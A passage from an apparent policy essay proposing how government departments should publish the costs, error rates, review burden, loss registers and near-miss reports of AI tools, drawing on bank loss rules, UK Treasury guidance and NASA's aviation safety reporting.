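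Checking also limits how much a better model can help. OpenAI said its models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional office work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that experts took 404 minutes per task and needed 109 minutes to review a result. Even if a model wrote its drafts instantly, an office that reviewed all of them could work at most 3.7 times faster (404 ÷ 109).

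An office can cut the checking by choosing a tool that helps reviewers decide where to look. Ahuja ran six kinds of document work through four models, each set up in three ways, and calculated what share of the output a person had to review to keep errors under 1%:

| Set-up | Share a person must review | Error limit held in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain tool | 100% | 20 of 20 cases |
| Tool cites its sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
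| The same, and the tool re-checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

A reviewer has to check every answer from a plain tool, because nothing shows which answers are less reliable. When each answer comes with a stated confidence, the reviewer can start with the least certain and stop at a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the errors made the plain tool's review burden look like 37.5% instead of 100%, so buyers should ask vendors how they chose theirs. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real files, so a benefits office would probably have to check more.

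If the invented office cut its rework from four minutes to two without letting through more errors, its net benefit would rise from −£62,000 to about £30,000.

False alarms take as long to check as real errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible mistakes in US food-aid payments for a person to check. The main version assumes five minutes per flag. Reviewing cases by risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as combining risk-based review with AI flags when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when each took ten. The extra minutes corrected no additional errors. An office that logs only the time spent on genuine mistakes would miss much of the cost of checking flags.

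### When nobody is left to check

Some agencies no longer have enough people to do the checking. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Agriculture Department, who wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Rojas works on IT and security and may not have had benefit decisions in mind. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people in the loop. At the same event, a State Department official estimated that its chatbot saves staff two hours a week, but the article doesn't say how much time they spend checking its output.

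Removing the checkers can be a sound decision. In the invented office, supervisors' checking is worth £183,000 a year if half their time would otherwise have gone into useful work. At £300 per wrong decision, the checking pays for itself if it stops more than about 610 wrong decisions a year, or 1.5% of the total. To show that fewer than 1.5% of drafts are wrong, the office needs a clean run of checks. Lijo gives the rule of thumb, for 95% confidence:

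Checks needed without a single error = 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

Here that comes to 3 ÷ 0.015 = 200 drafts, all correct. The run has to cover the kind of work the office does and be repeated for each new version of the model.

Another AI model could check the drafts, but it also needs an accurate error rate. Lijo had one model check financial briefs drafted by another. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When the reviewer was told this, no error got through. When it was told that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. In a separate test, the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs, so the review only added cost. The office has to sample its drafts to find out how often they contain errors.

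### A register of failures

Failures that affected people outside the agency belong in a register, with one entry for each event. Large banks already keep such registers under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold that covers losses from causes such as fraud, system breakdowns and processing mistakes. They record every loss above €20,000, keep ten years of data, and have someone independent review it. For each event they record the amount before and after recoveries, the cause, and the dates when it began, when the bank discovered it, and when it entered the accounts.

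An entry for the invented office might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event | After a model update, the assistant misread dates on foreign payslips, and 240 people received too little |
| Began, discovered, entered in accounts | 3 March, 19 May, 30 June |
| Gross loss | £84,000 (£48,000 of staff time, £36,000 of compensation) |
| Recovered | £10,000 from the vendor |
| Net loss | £74,000 |
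| Borne by the public | £31,000 in late payments, since repaid |
| Cause | Nobody re-ran the test cases after the update |
| Action | Updates now wait until the test cases pass |

The first two dates are 77 days apart. Publishing the median delay between start and discovery would show how well an office's monitoring works, which is more useful than a statement that monitoring exists.

Several of the Basel rules are worth copying because they block obvious ways to misstate losses. A bank can subtract a recovery only after the money arrives. It must count legal fees as part of the loss, but not later upgrades. It records a lawsuit when it sets money aside for the likely cost, not years later when it pays. If it overcharges customers and refunds them in a later accounting period, it can't cancel the refund against the earlier overcharge. Under that last rule, a government would have to record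 wrongly collected debts as a loss event even if it paid everyone back.

Small losses with one cause should go into a single entry. If a faulty update produces 1,000 wrong decisions at £300 each, every one falls below a bank's threshold, but together they cost £300,000. Robodebt's refunds averaged only about A$2,000 per person but added up in the same way.

British public bodies must already keep a record of their losses. *Managing Public Money* requires the record to show the nature, gross amount and cause of each loss, the action taken, and any money recovered. If losses total more than £300,000, the accounts must include a losses statement and a separate note on each loss above that amount. The *Scottish Public Finance Manual* uses the same threshold.

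These rules protect public money, so they don't cover much of the harm an AI system can do. A wrong refusal costs the department nothing and isn't a loss in its accounts. The Treasury also tells departments not to treat claims that were "wrongly identified or presented" as claims they have waived. A department that cancelled thousands of false debts before anyone paid could therefore leave them out of its losses statement. An AI register needs a field for losses to members of the public.

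The record of losses also has to be searchable. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office* records an MP asking for the nature, cause and amount of the department's losses below £300,000 between 2018 and 2021. The department replied that this would need a manual search of payment records at disproportionate cost, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's requirement to keep an up-to-date record.

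A register can be worthwhile even when its total has no direct consequences. Under the Basel formula, high past losses increase the capital that a large bank must hold, but national supervisors can waive this rule, and the European Union has done so. According to a European Banking Authority text reproduced by RegAlert, EU banks with a business indicator (a measure of their volume of business) above €750 million must still keep ten years of loss data. A&O Shearman's *EBA publishes final RTS for operational risk loss under CRR3* (2025) reports that the authority published its final standards for recording losses in August 2025. A department could likewise keep a register without linking it to anyone's budget, which would give officials less reason to hide entries.

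### Near misses

The false report of suicidal thoughts that a social worker deleted in time caused no loss, so it would not appear in a bank's register. Aviation has a separate system for such cases. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington because the crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that the airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

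In 1976 NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since received over 2.3 million reports and now gets more than 10,000 a month. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it but doesn't run it. The FAA's reason, quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, was that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

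NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles aviation safety reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They remove every name, destroy the original, and send a warning to whoever can fix the problem. After one warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The FAA doesn't fine or suspend people who report their own violation to NASA within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if they have had no other violation in the past five years.

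A government could offer caseworkers similar terms. A caseworker who reported within ten days that they had nearly sent out an invented fact would face no discipline, while a manager who hid the results of a pilot would get no protection. The reports should go to a body that neither bought the tool nor audits the department. Parker proposes a What Works Centre for Public Sector AI to assess tools, which could also collect reports of near misses. Dozens of offices may use the same vendor's model, so a warning from one council could help all the others. Last year, 85 local authorities used the same AI transcription tool.

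The number of near-miss reports is useless as a score, because a rise can mean more danger or more willingness to report. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because far fewer planes were flying. If the one-page report judged offices by this number, staff would stop reporting near misses. It should describe what the office changed in response to them and leave the count out of the net benefit.

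### Putting a range on rare failures

A register can't show the cost of a disaster that hasn't happened. The invented office puts the risk of a £20 million failure at 0.5% a year, so it has about a 95% chance of running the tool for ten years without one. The £100,000 on the risk line will look overcautious each year, but a government with 200 such systems should expect one of these failures a year.

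The probability has to come from other systems. Suppose departments pool their registers and find one failure of this size in 200 system-years, such as 50 similar systems each running for four years. That gives the 0.5% a year. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36 per year, which puts the risk cost between £2,500 and £557,000. The page should print that range beside the £100,000. Even if the pooled registers contained no failures, the rule of three used for clean checks would put the upper limit at 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5% a year, or £300,000.

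The size of the failure is easier to work out, because officials can break it into parts. Suppose a bad update causes 1,000 wrong decisions a month, and each costs £1,500 because people go without money for so long. If nobody notices for a year and the department then pays £2 million for an inquiry:

12 months × 1,000 × £1,500 + £2 million = £20 million

If the office re-checks 100 random decisions a month, it should see the number of wrong ones jump from about five to 35, and it could stop the tool within two months:

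2 months × 1,000 × £1,500 + £2 million = £5 million

The expected cost falls from £100,000 to £25,000 a year. The monthly checks take half an hour each and cost £15,000, so they are worth doing. They raise the net benefit from −£62,000 to almost zero. Officials who write down the scenario this way can see which safeguard to buy, which they can't see from a red, amber or green rating.

People outside the project should choose the probability, since the project team benefits from a low one. They also have to avoid counting a disaster twice. If the £20 million failure happens, the actual loss goes on the failure line, and an account of the system's whole life should include that loss but drop the yearly risk charges, which were only an estimate of it.

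### Objections

Filling in the page takes time. To compare error rates, the invented office might re-check 1,000 decisions made with the tool and 1,000 made without it. At half an hour each, that would cost £25,000, or 8% of what the office pays for licences and support, and it belongs in the full cost. The monthly checks could supply the 1,000 decisions made with the tool, and an office that already samples its decisions for accuracy only has to record which ones involved AI. The same exercise would not be worthwhile for a tool that costs £10,000 a year. Searching records that weren't designed for this is also expensive, as the Home Office found, so it is cheapest to add a field for the AI system before the rollout.

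Publicity is a harder problem because the first department to publish its errors will look worse than those that stay silent. Parker warns that one high-profile transcription error could make a whole sector abandon the technology. That danger is real, but secrecy increases it, because an error shocks people most when they have never seen an error rate. Departments could publish on the same day and print the old process's errors beside the new ones, so that a journalist who reads of 2,000 wrong decisions with the tool also sees the 1,600 without it. They should never name staff or claimants, and they should keep near-miss reports confidential, as aviation does.

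Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed cost produces false precision if the result is reported as a single figure, as some officials will object. If re-checking 1,000 decisions from each process finds 5% wrong with the tool and 4% without it, that result is consistent with anything from about 330 fewer wrong decisions a year to 1,130 more. The failure cost could then be anywhere between a gain of £98,000 and a loss of £338,000. The £1.83 million figure is at least as falsely precise, and is given without a range. Parker advises reporting ranges instead of headline figures.

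Lijo avoids setting a price on errors by calculating the price at which the decision changes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks pays only if an error costs less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to put right. For the invented office:

(£458,000 − £300,000 − £100,000) ÷ 400 = £146 per wrong decision

If all the freed time were put to use, the figure would be about £1,290. Readers who think £300 is too high or too low can judge for themselves. In this office, uncertainty about how much of the freed time is used matters more than uncertainty about the cost of an error, and managers can reduce the former by counting cases.

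The last objection is that a demanding report will delay useful systems, and nobody publishes what a department loses by not buying a system. If the invented office put all its freed time to use, each month without the tool would cost about £33,000. Delay can also prolong harm. If the tool cut wrong decisions by 400 a year instead of adding 400, its net benefit would be £178,000 even with half the freed time wasted. Parker notes that social workers spend only about 20% of the week in direct contact with the people they support, and that AI notes may be at least as good as a stretched social worker's.

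Most tools should be allowed to start without a published page, which the department should publish after a year of use. A department that uses a tool only to draft internal summaries can start immediately and keep records. A system that can stop someone's income should wait until the office has measured the error rate of the old process and set up monthly checks, because a month's delay does much less harm than a year of unnoticed mistakes. The department's yearly list should also include rejected proposals, with the net benefit officials expected from each, so that readers can see when the department was too cautious.

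### Which systems need the full page

| System | What the department publishes |
| --- | --- |
| Any AI system | Yearly cost, number of active users, failures in the register |
| Costs over £100,000 a year, or a minister, department or vendor has announced a saving from it | The full page, with the department's own evaluators |
| Can refuse, stop, reduce or reclaim a payment or service, whatever it costs | The full page, outside reviewers and monthly re-checks |

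The £100,000 threshold is a judgement, chosen so that a £25,000 re-check costs at most a quarter of the system's yearly bill. Departments should add up all licences for the same product and use the cost of the planned rollout. Otherwise, a large purchase could be split into twenty small pilots that each fall below the threshold.

Risk has to take priority over cost, because a cheap model can make thousands of decisions. The Treasury's £300,000 threshold for losses is a poor guide. If a system wrongly takes £250 from each of 1,000 claimants, the total loss is £250,000, which is below the threshold, and each individual loss is far below it. The test in the last row is also a question of fact, unlike the American "principal basis" test, which agencies apply inconsistently.

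The rule about announcements should apply to systems of any size. A department that doesn't want to fill in the page can avoid it by not claiming a saving, which would be better than what happens now.

### How existing schemes compare

| Scheme | What it publishes | What it lacks for an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US AI inventory (OMB) | Expected benefits for each listed use | Costs, measured results, errors |
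| British efficiency reporting (HM Treasury) | Savings after investment and running costs | A line for rework or errors |
| British losses statement (HM Treasury) | Total losses above £300,000, with notes on large ones | Losses borne by the public, and the system that caused each loss |
| Bank loss disclosure (Basel Committee) | Yearly losses over ten years | Benefits and near misses |
| Aviation near-miss reports (NASA) | Accounts of incidents without names | Costs and rates |

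The banks' scheme shows that organisations can publish failure totals every year and stay in business. Their disclosure template, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), includes the average yearly loss over ten years after recoveries, and the threshold the bank used. Banks must also disclose the number and amount of losses their supervisor let them exclude. A government that removed a failed system from its averages could disclose the exclusion in the same way.

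British departments could start without a new law. Their annual reports must now disclose efficiencies and already contain the losses statement, but readers can't match the two because departments don't have to name the system behind each figure. If the Treasury required departments to use the same reference number for an AI system in both places, readers could see which losses came from the tool behind a claimed saving.
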